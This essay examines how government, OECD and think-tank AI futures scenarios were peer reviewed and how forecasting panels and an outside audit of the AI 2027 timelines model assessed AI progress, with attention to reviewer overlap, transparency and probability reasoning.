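Players in a tabletop exercise face a crisis that the designers have already settled. Outsiders have more influence over written scenarios, because most organisations consult specialists while drafting them. This is a loose form of peer review. A journal editor can reject a paper if reviewers find serious faults, but scenario writers usually choose their own reviewers and decide which comments to accept.

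Timing matters as much as the choice of reviewers. A specialist who joins while the writers are still choosing critical uncertainties can persuade them to add an axis. Once the draft is finished, a reviewer can still correct a figure, but the writers would have to start again to add an important factor they had missed.

### Britain's reviewers in 2023

Eight experts reviewed the UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. They included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, who both worry that people could lose control of AI, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about the technology. Such a panel is well placed to catch both alarmism and complacency. But according to the UK government, the reviewers "only provided comments for consideration", and the paper does not represent their views. Readers can't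 tell whether reviewers such as Narayanan and Christiano thought it overstated or understated the risks.

The panel reviewed the discussion paper but not the scenarios. Of its eight members, only the safety engineer John McDermid is also among the outside experts GO-Science thanks for helping with its first scenario set. More than 70 people from universities, companies and government contributed to that set, first in workshops and then in rounds of peer review. They had more influence than the panel because they helped identify the uncertainties and voted on the shortlist of 13 combinations.

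About 20 public bodies also took part, including the Treasury, the Food Standards Agency and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Officials can check whether a scenario would help a department make a decision, which outside specialists can't do. The US National Academies, which advise the federal government on science, similarly say that qualified peers can judge a document's technical merit but often can't weigh it against legal duties, costs and other priorities.

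GO-Science concedes that the work and its review were quick because of the summit, "meaning certain evidence or perspectives may have been missed". The National Academies warn that review loses value when decision-makers take criticism lightly to meet a deadline. Nothing shows that this happened in Britain. The text is dated January 2024, but the office did not publish it until April 2025, which left time for a slower second review.

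The office names 29 outside experts. Six worked for Google DeepMind, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and one worked partly for Anthropic. People at these companies know about systems the public has not seen, but they also have a commercial interest in how governments imagine the future of AI. The peer review bulletin from OMB, the White House budget office, requires American agencies to address reviewers' independence from the agency and their conflicts of interest, including ties to regulated businesses. The British office printed its experts' affiliations, so readers can see their ties, but it did not explain how it had allowed for them.

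### What reviewers changed in 2026

For the second set, 13 departments and agencies joined the workshops and 16 outside experts helped. Only one of the 16 came from a leading AI developer, and several specialise in economics or the labour market. The Government Office for Science says the 16 took part in peer review "and/or" gave advice at various stages, so it is unclear which of them read a full draft without having helped to shape it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, both took part in the workshops and had a member of staff on the project team.

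The office says peer review led to three changes. It lists further revisions in an annex, with a reason for each, but does not say who proposed them.

| Change since the 2023 set | Reason given | Credited to reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Labour displacement gets its own axis | Wide use of AI and its effect on jobs are separate matters | Yes |
| Constraints move from the access axis to capability | They affect capability more directly | Yes |
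| Several axes get new titles | The new titles describe the contents better | Yes |
| Slow Burn: access rises from 1 to 2 | Open models would remain fairly accessible | No |
| Slow Burn: adoption falls from 2 to 1 | This is the lowest plausible level for 2030 | No |
| Open Frontier: capability falls from 3 to 1 | The scenario should show a slowdown | No |
| Augmented Growth replaces Unpredictable Advanced AI | The old scenario overlapped with another, and the new one shows progress on safety | No |
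| Transformation Economy: adoption rises from 3 to 5 | Mass job losses require many firms to adopt AI | No |
| Take-Off: security falls from 4 to 1 | The score should fit the themes of the merged scenario | No |
| Take-Off: cooperation falls from 2 to 1 | The race between countries is a main theme | No |

The credited changes concern how the framework is organised. One important change gave jobs and adoption separate axes. When they shared an axis, the scores could not show whether AI was helping most workers in a country or replacing them. Now Augmented Growth can score 4 for adoption and only 2 for labour displacement.

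The other revisions change what happens in the scenarios. Lowering Take-Off's security score, for example, removed the only future that combined the highest capability score with a high score for safety. Reviewers may have asked for this change, objected to it or never discussed it. The annex also omits some changes that are visible in the scores printed in the two sets. Transformation Economy fell from 4 to 3 for capability and from 5 to 4 for security, while Take-Off fell from 5 to 4 for adoption and rose from 1 to 2 for access. These omissions are forgivable because the office promises only the key differences and the scales themselves have shifted, but they make it harder to work out what the writers changed their minds about.

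Some inconsistencies survived the review. Slow Burn's access score still differs between the annex and the narrative, and the Government Office for Science gives two conflicting figures for the speed of AI progress. It reports that the task horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That 180-fold increase is about 7.5 doublings in 23 months, or one about every three months. Elsewhere it gives the doubling time as about seven months.

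When two figures could both count as the recent rate, as in the OECD set, readers need to know which one the middle trajectory continues. Specialists who comment on the argument in their own field may never compare numbers in different chapters, so a separate reviewer needs to do that.

### Nine interviews, an expert group and nine delegations

The OECD consulted specialists before settling its scenarios, then had a larger group review them. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine experts in computer science and robotics: eight academics from Britain, Canada, Chile, Ireland, Japan, Sweden and the US, and Jonas Sandbrink of AISI. None is listed as working for an AI company, and none works in China.

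The interviewers asked what the best AI systems would do reliably in 2030, what they would still be unable to do, how much human help they would need, and how capable the most general system or network of systems would be. They also asked about the main uncertainties, whether different abilities would improve together, and when, if ever, AI would outperform people at most things with little human input. Finally, they asked what evidence counted for and against the expert's expectations. This is probably the most useful of the eight questions, because other people can examine an argument more easily than a hunch.

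The experts expected rapid progress in mathematics, programming, specialised knowledge, digital assistants, and the combined use of text, images and sound. They expected slower progress in robotics, creativity, long-term planning and open-ended social tasks, though they thought rapid progress was possible there too. They disagreed about whether present methods could overcome AI's weakness in memory and learning. These answers fit the OECD's variants closely. Robotics lags in Digital-only AI, and memory lags in Forgetful AI.

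Hobbs and colleagues report the experts' answers only in combined form. Some of the nine experts thought superintelligence plausible by 2030, and some thought a stall plausible, but "some" could mean two or six. A table of anonymous answers would have taken half a page and shown how widely the experts differed.

The interviews also supplied assumptions more than they tested them. None of the eight questions was about the rules for extrapolating task horizons, such as the assumption that each doubling comes 10% faster than the last if progress accelerates. Someone needed to work through the arithmetic of those rules, and the apparent mistake in the row for science questions suggests that nobody did so thoroughly.

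The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures reviewed the proposed scenarios. Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi of IBM and Michael Schönstein of the German Federal Chancellery have co-chaired the group, and Russell was also one of the nine interviewees. Its members had long experience with this kind of exercise. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024) describes a survey in which they considered 43 possible risks of AI, 21 benefits and 67 solutions. Hobbs and colleagues refined the scenarios after the review, but they give no example of a change.

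The group was not fully independent of the paper's authors. Two of the six opened meetings of the group, Karine Perset in November 2024 and Luis Aranda in March 2025. It is normal for staff at an international organisation to both run expert groups and write papers, but it meant that the reviewers were commenting on their hosts' work.

The November meeting took place under the Chatham House Rule (OECD, 2025). After the March meeting, where members discussed AI capabilities and agents, the OECD (2025) invited further thoughts by email and included them in the published summary. Readers can therefore learn what the group discussed but not who said what. The same approach would work for comments on a draft if the summary paired each objection with the authors' response.

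Hobbs and colleagues also thank the national delegations of Brazil, Greece, India, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Slovenia, Spain, Türkiye and the United Kingdom for their insights. The list does not include the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. The delegations had little reason to protect their countries' reputations, as diplomats reviewing an international report may try to do, because the scenarios describe what AI can do and hardly mention particular countries. Scenarios about arms races or market power would give them much more to dispute.

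### Review at think tanks

The Centre for Future Generations gives the fullest account of its review. Its *Advanced AI Possible Futures* explains that the team invited experts in July and August 2024, sent them a first draft in September and held structured discussions in November. Some experts who missed the discussions sent written comments or spoke to the team between January and April 2025. The team asked everyone general questions and asked specialists about their own fields. For instance, it asked biosecurity experts whether advanced AI could help someone develop a biological weapon. It then grouped similar comments, checked them for consistency and drew up a list of changes.

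At least one reviewer comment changed the scenarios substantially. The Arms Race scenario originally assumed that competition between the US and China would lead to acute conflict. Reviewers suggested that the rivals might act more cautiously and settle into a lasting standoff, so CFG wrote the Multipolar World ending alongside Hot War. A foreign ministry can now compare a war and an uneasy peace that begin the same way. Reviewers also prompted CFG to write more about how AI would affect major economies.

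CFG says the Delphi method inspired its process. In a standard Delphi study, experts give their judgements anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. CFG's experts instead discussed the drafts together online, which made it easier to develop ideas but also easier for a confident speaker to sway the others. The team also made late additions that did not go through the structured review, including a new ending for Takeoff after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its models.

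Unlike the British government, CFG left out people with direct ties to the AI industry, to keep commercial interests out of the scenarios. It lost some inside knowledge as a result. The group was still not neutral, because many members came from organisations that work on the dangers of advanced AI. CFG says the group had 20 people but lists 18 names. It thanks Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, for contributing several experts, but lists nobody with that affiliation. Readers therefore can't tell who checked the assumptions about China, which two of the five scenarios largely depend on.

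RAND holds all its research to the six pillars of its *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* (2022), which it applies when a project starts, while it is under way and when the product is ready for review. The early check is especially valuable for scenario work, because a team can still easily change its grid or script at that point. RAND also commits in *Research Integrity* to avoiding real and apparent financial conflicts of interest.

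General standards can require analysts to explain why they chose a particular crisis and to admit what they don't know. Judging whether a robot insurgency is plausible still depends on who reviews the script and what they believe about AI. A reader of an exercise report would therefore learn more from the reviewers' main objections than from the standards they applied.

### What members of the public made of the first British set

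The British government also tried the 2023 scenarios on people with no special knowledge of AI. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* describes the exercise, which the research company Thinks ran with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body. Thinks recruited 32 people in three places, with varied backgrounds and opinions about AI, and each attended two workshops.

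In the first workshop, held face to face, participants ranked the importance of safety, capability, use and constraints, and then discussed the risks, opportunities and plausibility of each scenario. The organisers reminded them that the scenarios were gloomy because they left out new regulation. At the end, participants looked at their ranking again. In the second workshop, held online, they reviewed the researchers' findings from the first and discussed who should act on them.

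Participants agreed that safety mattered most, and accepted that this might mean less capable AI. They wanted the government and regulators to keep AI safe and protect jobs. They could imagine risks more easily than benefits, although medical advances appealed to them.

The participants' views on plausibility are the most relevant to a review of assumptions. They found "Unpredictable Advanced AI" largely plausible, and some thought it was already beginning. They considered the job losses and public backlash in "AI Disrupts the Workforce" inevitable. They were divided about "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge" and "AI Disappoints", though for the latter some pointed to earlier technologies that had not lived up to the hype. These judgements are weak evidence about AI itself, because the participants had only just begun to study it, but they help a government predict which warnings people will believe.

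Workshop participants did not understand how the economy could grow in AI Disrupts the Workforce if "a nation of unemployed people" had no money to spend. In its 2026 successor, Transformation Economy, lost wages reduce spending and growth falls. There is no evidence that the workshops led to this change, and economists could easily have raised the same objection. Still, the objection was a good one, and it shows that non-specialists can find a weak link in a causal story when the link concerns ordinary life.

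The office admits that the exercise was smaller and quicker than it would have liked. A group of 32 people can reveal a range of reactions but can't show how common each one is in Britain. The participants also had little influence over the scenarios, which others had already devised. The office describes no similar exercise for the 2026 set.

Researchers on another British project, about the skills people will need for AI, involved the public earlier. The UK government reports that they developed draft scenarios in a public dialogue, then took them to stakeholders to refine and test. Participants also questioned the project's evidence review, which suggested that digital skills might need updating every three years, because they expected AI tools to become easier to use. If they are right, a government could spend a lot of money on courses that few people need. Such objections are most useful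 while the scenarios are still in draft.

### The same people in several projects

The British, OECD and CFG sets all include a future in which AI progress slows and one in which it accelerates sharply. Many of the same people worked on several of these projects, so the agreement is less impressive than if separate groups had reached it independently.

| Person | Part in different projects |
|---|---|
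| Hamish Hobbs | Lead author of the OECD set; outside expert for the 2026 British set; adviser to CFG |
| Dexter Docherty | Co-author of the OECD set; outside expert for the 2023 British set; adviser to CFG |
| Yoshua Bengio | Reviewer of the 2023 discussion paper; OECD interviewee; chair of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
| Nick Jennings | Outside expert for the 2023 British set; OECD interviewee |
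| Francesca Rossi | Co-chair of the OECD's expert group; outside expert for the 2026 British set |
| Anton Korinek | Outside expert for both British sets; co-organiser of the IMF's workshop |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Outside expert for the 2026 British set; adviser to CFG |
| Shahar Avin | Outside expert for the 2023 British set; co-author of the study of Intelligence Rising |
| Duncan Cass-Beggs and Matthew da Mota | Authors of the Canadian security scenarios; advisers to CFG |

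The institutions involved overlap too. AISI helped write the 2026 British scenarios, supplied an interviewee to the OECD and worked with RAND on its European exercises. The British delegation commented on the OECD paper, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* drew on the OECD's trajectories.

The two sets also share some wording. In both the OECD's accelerating class and the fastest British trajectory, robots "handle complex tasks in dynamic real-world environments in many industries and roles". The Government Office for Science openly lists the OECD paper in its references, but a planner should still count the shared description of robots as one judgement.

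A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of agreement. Suppose that k groups estimate the same quantity, that their errors are equally large on average, and that any two groups' errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of their estimates is then only as accurate as the average of n independent estimates, where

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between groups is 0.5, three groups are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones. If it is 0.8, they are equivalent to 1.15, so the second and third groups add almost nothing. However many groups join, the equivalent number can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 2 for a correlation of 0.5. Nobody has measured the correlation between these scenario sets, and plausibility isn't a single number that can be averaged. But the correlation is unlikely to be near zero, because the groups share advisers, sources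 and sentences.

Sharing advisers also has advantages. The field is small, and a rule against using the same expert twice would exclude many of the people who know most about it. Hobbs could warn the British team about problems the OECD had already faced. The shared advisers also did not make the sets of scenarios identical. The OECD included a stall in AI progress, which the British government did not, and CFG gave far more space to war and diplomacy.

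Organisations could reduce the problem by inviting some reviewers who have not worked on any other scenario set and stating which of the other reviewers have. The British office lists Hobbs under the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and Docherty became linked to the OECD set only later. Readers have to compare several lists of acknowledgements to find these connections.

### Published comments and private ones

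GO-Science, the OECD and CFG have named people who helped them and described some changes, but they have not published the comments. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scenarios were one of CFG's models, lets anyone who claims relevant expertise review a draft. It publishes the comments and its authors' responses after the assessment is complete.

Under the IPCC's (2018) procedures, experts review the first draft of a report, and governments and experts review the second. Authors must respond to every comment, and separate review editors oversee how they do so. Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which gives them far more power than the delegations that commented on the OECD's working paper had.

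The files preserve objections that the authors rejected. In comments on the fifth assessment, for example, reviewers called the physical science volume's authors biased. The authors replied, in a file published by the IPCC, that they had been selected mainly for scientific excellence and that the reviewers had offered little evidence for the charge. The reply is rather defensive, but readers can judge it against the complaint.

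Openness also lets researchers study the review itself. Political scientists have found that IPCC authors tend to favour comments from their home governments, probably because it helps their careers. Without it, nobody can check the British AI scenarios for a similar bias, such as giving officials' comments more weight than professors', or less.

Openness also matters for AI scenarios because their reviewers may be the first independent experts to check some of the claims the scenarios rely on. The IPCC relies mostly on research that journals have already reviewed. The Government Office for Science cites many academic papers, but also company announcements, news reports and social media posts, because journals are too slow for a technology that changes every few months.

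The IPCC's review system has drawbacks. In an authors' survey published by the IPCC (2023), respondents complained that outdated tools for handling comments made the work slower and harder. Robertson (2025), in *Blurred boundaries at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, reports that some comments on a chapter were missing from the public files, and uploaded the original spreadsheet. An AI scenario team would have much less to process if it used a few dozen reviewers instead of an open call. It could also avoid delaying the scenarios by publishing the comments some weeks after them.

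A stronger argument for confidentiality is that people speak more freely in private. CCST, which gives scientific advice to California's legislature, keeps its reviewers' names confidential until it publishes a study, to prevent outside pressure and encourage candour. This argument is especially strong for AI. An employee of an AI company might not want to criticise its safety work in public, and a defence official can't explain in an open document why a scenario underestimates a weapon. If every comment were public and signed, some of the best-informed reviewers would probably offer only praise or decline to take part.

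But this argument only justifies hiding who made a comment. The British and OECD teams did nearly the opposite, publishing reviewers' names without their comments, which lends a set of scenarios the authority of famous experts while concealing their doubts. A team could instead list its reviewers and publish their main objections unsigned, each with a reply, leaving out only what would expose a secret or identify the speaker. If the British office had done this in 2026, a department using Take-Off could check whether anyone objected when the writers cut Take-Off's security score from 4 to 1, and how the writers replied.

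## Probabilities and outside audits

The British and OECD scenarios don't include probabilities, so reviewers had none to dispute. The Government Office for Science gave no probabilities, citing deep uncertainty, and Hobbs and colleagues assigned none to the OECD's four classes. Many forecasters consider this a mistake. They argue that anyone who acts on a scenario has already judged how likely it is, and should write that judgement down so that others can correct it.

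### The odds behind a decision

Suppose a health ministry can spend £20 million on backup systems that would save £400 million if AI agents attacked hospitals, and nothing otherwise. On average the spending pays if

p > C / L

where p is the probability of an attack, C is the cost of the systems and L is the loss they would prevent. Here the threshold is 20/400, or 5%. A ministry that buys the systems acts as if the chance were above 5%, and a ministry that declines acts as if it were below, even if nobody mentions a number.

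In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Eli Lifland applies this reasoning to the decision to attend law school. Law school costs a lot at the start and pays off over decades, so it makes less sense if AGI is near. Someone who dismisses AGI as too speculative to consider and enrols has in effect assumed that it is far away.

Appealing to extreme uncertainty does not avoid the problem. If AGI were equally likely to arrive in each of the next 1,000 years, the chance of it arriving within five years would be 0.5%, and few governments would prepare. If uncertainty instead means giving some weight to the views of the heads of AI companies, the chance is much higher. *The practical value of flawed models*, another reply to the same critic, argues that extreme uncertainty should imply a non-negligible chance of AGI within our lifetimes, and that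 most people who could prepare are doing almost nothing.

Scenario sets can also introduce odds that nobody chose as estimates. An official who favours actions that help in most of the scenarios gives every scenario equal weight. Two of the five British scenarios have slow AI progress, two have the middle trajectory and one has the fastest, so the official gives these rates of progress weights of 40%, 40% and 20%. In the Canadian security set, the weight on superintelligence would be 60%.

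There are still good reasons not to print a probability beside every scenario. The ministry in the example only needs to know whether the chance is above 5%, which is easier to judge than the chance itself. Probabilities also make sense only for outcomes that don't overlap and together cover every possibility. The OECD's four classes roughly meet this condition, but the five British narratives describe only five of 15,625 possible combinations of scores, and the probability of any one is tiny. The British scenarios also assume that the government does nothing new, which the office considers implausible. It would be more useful to estimate how likely mass unemployment is under each policy than how likely Transformation Economy is overall.

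The OECD therefore has a weaker case than the British office for leaving out probabilities. Even rough ranges for its four scenario classes would have helped a finance ministry judge how seriously to take a stall in AI progress.

### Why a detailed story seems likelier than it is

A narrative needs a different warning, because a chain of likely steps can still be unlikely as a whole. If each of five steps is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A reader who finds each step convincing may well give the whole story 80%, more than twice the correct figure. Each step would have to be almost 96% likely for the whole story to be 80% likely.

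This arithmetic lowers the probability of the story more than that of its ending, which could come about in other ways. In *AI 2027*, China steals a model on the way to superintelligence, but a company could build superintelligence without a theft. Critics who multiply the probabilities of the steps and conclude that the outcome is improbable overlook these other ways, and so make the opposite mistake from the trusting reader.

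The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested how scenario exercises affect experts' judgement and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Experts estimated the chances of political futures, such as Canada breaking up, and worked through scenarios that could lead to them. The exercises inflated their estimates. As the experts considered more specific versions of the futures, their probabilities came to total more than 100%, which is impossible for mutually exclusive outcomes. Experts who drew on many ideas were more susceptible than those who relied on one big theory, probably because they could more easily imagine how each future might come about.

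For example, an expert might put the chance of a break-up at 20%, then think of four routes to it and give each a modest 10%. The total is now 40%, double the original estimate, though the expert has learned nothing new about the country.

Tetlock's experiments suggest that scenario exercises can distort the judgement of the open-minded people whom organisers most like to invite, though the experiments were about politics, not AI. An official who had never considered anything but the status quo might benefit from somewhat inflating the probabilities of other outcomes. A simple remedy for the distortion is to require each expert's probabilities to add up to 100%.

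### Panels that put odds on AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, has surveyed the same panel repeatedly since 2025. The panel includes a few hundred AI scientists, industry figures, economists and policy researchers, 60 superforecasters who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute weights the public's answers to represent the US population.

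One question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* offers experts three descriptions of AI in 2030. With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. Moderate progress lies in between. *Introducing LEAP* originally reported that experts gave slow progress a 28% chance and rapid progress 23%, which leaves 49% for moderate progress.

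*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the panel had forecast its members' future opinions, not the probability of each scenario. The institute asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as "best matching the general level of AI progress". One forecaster might know exactly what AI will be like in 2030 but expect the panel to split 28%, 49% and 23% over how to describe it. Another might expect a unanimous verdict and give the three possible verdicts those same chances. Both would enter identical numbers, but only the second forecaster's would be probabilities of the scenarios.

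The words "best matching" also affect the 28% figure. A panellist who expects AI to stall completely would have to choose slow progress, the nearest description on offer, so the figure includes every slower future. The institute agreed to state in a later version that the figures refer to the best match. They are still a reasonable summary of expectations, but a planner can't use them to estimate how likely a stall is.

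An average forecast also hides a lot of disagreement. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from differences between experts. A ministry that consulted three of them might easily get three incompatible plans.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40% (0.8 × 50%). It reaches 50% around 2057 if we interpolate between the published figures.

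Later surveys make more direct use of the scenarios. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panellists estimated various harms on the assumption that progress to 2030 is slow, and again on the assumption that it is rapid. These are the median experts' answers:

| Outcome | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
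| The same, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Another survey covered benefits in the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that these benefits could include a ten-year increase in life expectancy.

This design is a sensible compromise because it keeps the contrasting futures and quantifies the consequences that a department must plan for. A police force could budget for $46 billion in losses and prepare a way to expand if progress was rapid. The tiny probabilities of catastrophe deserve less trust, since nobody has a track record of forecasting such events.

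The panel's record on AI progress is poor so far. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares its forecasts with events. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, predicted that AI would score 32% on a difficult mathematics benchmark by the end of 2026, which was more than most panellists expected. The score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In spring 2026, the median expert expected the 80% task horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but a model had already reached 3.1 hours when the survey closed. Murphy and colleagues had reported a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September 2026.

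Forecasters did better on the economy, where most correctly expected little effect on output and employment by now. Their numbers are still a better guide to what specialists believe than to how fast AI will improve. But Todd could find the errors only because the forecasts had numbers and dates, which a claim that rapid progress is "plausible" lacks. Todd also identified a cause of the errors. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster trend of the previous year would last, and Todd's forecasts often assumed a pace between that trend and the slower one before it.

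The forecasting platform Metaculus and FLI, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, tried combining scenarios with forecasts on a smaller scale. They wrote four scenarios for 2030, then held a workshop to forecast related questions. Only five or six people answered each question on average, and the organisers warn against treating the results as authoritative.

Cost may soon no longer be a good reason for scenario exercises to omit forecasts. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Scenario planners mostly need conditional forecasts, such as how unemployment would change if progress were rapid. We don't yet know how well AI makes these, and it is hard to test because nobody can score a conditional forecast if the condition never comes true.

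### titotal's audit of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* with the code behind its dates and offered to pay people who found mistakes. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of one part of the forecast, the model that estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder". A superhuman coder is an AI system that can do any programming task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

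The simpler of the model's two methods extends the 80% task horizon from 15 minutes in early 2025. The horizon doubles in 4.5 months and keeps doubling until it is long enough for a superhuman coder. One forecaster set that threshold at six weeks of human work, and Lifland set it at ten years. In about 45% of the simulations, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Progress also speeds up in the model as AI begins to help with research.

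That 10% drew titotal's main objection. With these numbers, the horizon becomes infinite after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, by the same arithmetic as in the OECD's accelerating class. This is true whatever the starting horizon, so an AI system that could manage only 15 nanoseconds of human work in 2025 would have an infinite horizon on the same day as one that could manage 15 minutes. The original model also treated the 10% as exactly known, although it was one of the most important numbers in the model. At 8% the limit would be 56 months, and at 5% it would be 90.

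The AI Futures Project answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because how easily the horizon doubles depends on how capable AI already is. Under that rule, the system with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 160 years to reach 15 minutes. The reply is fair, since the nanosecond example shows that users can misuse the formula but doesn't show that the formula itself is absurd.

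It is harder to tell whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. AI Futures Project gives two arguments that it does. First, an AI system that outdoes people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, and a horizon that always doubles at the same pace can't become infinite in a finite time. Second, long tasks depend heavily on a few general skills, such as planning and noticing one's own mistakes, so an AI system that learns these skills for month-long tasks may need little more for year-long ones.

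The argument about infinite horizons is sound if such a system ever arrives, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration begins. Growth could look steady until shortly before that system arrives. The argument also doesn't support the 10% figure in particular. Lifland later estimated how hard various increases in the horizon would be, without knowing what the estimates implied for the model. Comparing hours with weeks implied that each doubling takes 7% less effort than the last, while comparing weeks with years implied 30%. The spread suggests that a single constant rate is too simple, as Lifland accepts, but the team found no better formula that was similarly simple. Even so, the team now thinks it should have assigned a probability above 45% to doublings getting shorter.

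titotal also ran the model backwards to see whether it fitted the past. A rough version of this test needs only a calculator. GPT-3, from mid-2020, had an 80% horizon of about 2 seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had one of 15 minutes. That is 8.8 doublings in about 57 months. A constant doubling time of 4.5 months would put the two models 40 months apart, while doublings that shorten by 10% would put them 69 months apart. Neither fits well. The AI Futures Project gives little weight to models as old as GPT-3 because the very short tasks used to test them differ from the rest.

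Running the full model backwards exposed a real error. The code implied that AI had slowed research down in earlier years, though the forecasters believed it had helped slightly. The cause was the way the code filled in the speed-up between the present and the arrival of the superhuman coder. Research was running at 1.1 times its normal speed and would reach 8.5 times. The code took the geometric mean of those figures for the halfway point:

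√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

Lifland had meant to apply this only to the part above normal speed:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

The published model greatly overestimated how much AI would speed up research in the middle of the forecast. Correcting this one mistake moved the median date nine months later.

The other method starts from a benchmark of AI research tasks. The team fitted a curve to past scores. The forecasters then adjusted the curve's results by judgement and entered by hand the dates when AI would reach the level of the best human. A reader could reasonably assume that those dates came directly from the curve. The AI Futures Project denies misrepresenting this but agrees that the description was unclear, and has rewritten it. It also apologised for a widely shared graph whose curve did not come from the model.

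The project paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Their corrections and a few small ones by the team moved the simpler method's median from August 2027 to November 2029, using Lifland's numbers. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

titotal concluded that people should not base life decisions on models without strong theoretical support or a good fit to data. The AI Futures Project replied that the alternative is intuition alone, and that intuition combined with a model is better. That is probably true for forecasters who know where the guesses are. It is much less clear for a minister who sees only a graph, and the project has since added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

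### Later dates, then earlier ones

The team built a new model and has kept revising its forecasts. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complains that when newspapers reported in January 2026 that the predicted date had moved back, several compared the old most likely year, 2027, with a new median. The median usually falls later than the most likely year in such forecasts, so the comparison exaggerated the delay. The team accepts some blame because it had not reported its old medians prominently.

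The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

In August, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added a method based on surveys of Anthropic's staff, who reported that AI had made coding 1.25 times as fast and, seven months later, 4 times as fast. The gain above normal speed grew from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings. Staff probably overestimate the gain. The doubling time is still right if they always do so by the same proportion, but not if their enthusiasm has grown as the tools improved.

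The largest revision came in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It relies mainly on a METR estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

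All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Once one exists, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give AI a 35% to 65% chance of being able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

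Lifland and colleagues checked the date in several ways. Most of their simple extrapolations gave the second half of 2027, and one gave mid-2028. When they kept only the simulations that matched a speed-up of 1.7, the model's median was February 2027. These methods are not independent, since some use the same METR estimate. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up from all causes were anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and if it were near 1.3, the case for 2027 would be much weaker.

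The return to 2027 doesn't refute titotal, who had criticised the reasoning behind the date and offered no rival date. A faulty model can produce a good date by luck. But correcting a model's errors doesn't necessarily make it more accurate, because other errors may have been cancelling them out. The team's later model, for example, predicted far too slow a change in the quantity it was designed to track.

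### Forecast or recommendation

Critics of *AI 2040* have less code to examine and mainly complain about what kind of document it is. A consultant the AI Futures Project paid to find faults in the drafts called it an optimistic forecast, somewhere between a prediction and a recommendation. Readers can't tell which events the team wants and which it included only because they seemed realistic.

The handover of control to AI in 2040 is the clearest example. It comes only two years after alignment becomes a proper science in the story, which gives most citizens little time to understand or consent to the change. The team might consider this pace ideal, or merely the slowest that politics would allow. The consultant suggested removing all dates after the treaty, so that progress in safety research and voters' choices would set the pace.

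The consultant also thinks the team expects too sudden a jump in AI's power. AI's test scores have risen enormously in ten years while its effects on the wider world have been modest, and the scenario doesn't explain why the next decade should differ. Kokotajlo sympathizes with the other criticisms but rejects this one. He points out that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted, and that speeding up research within those companies may be AI's most important real-world effect.

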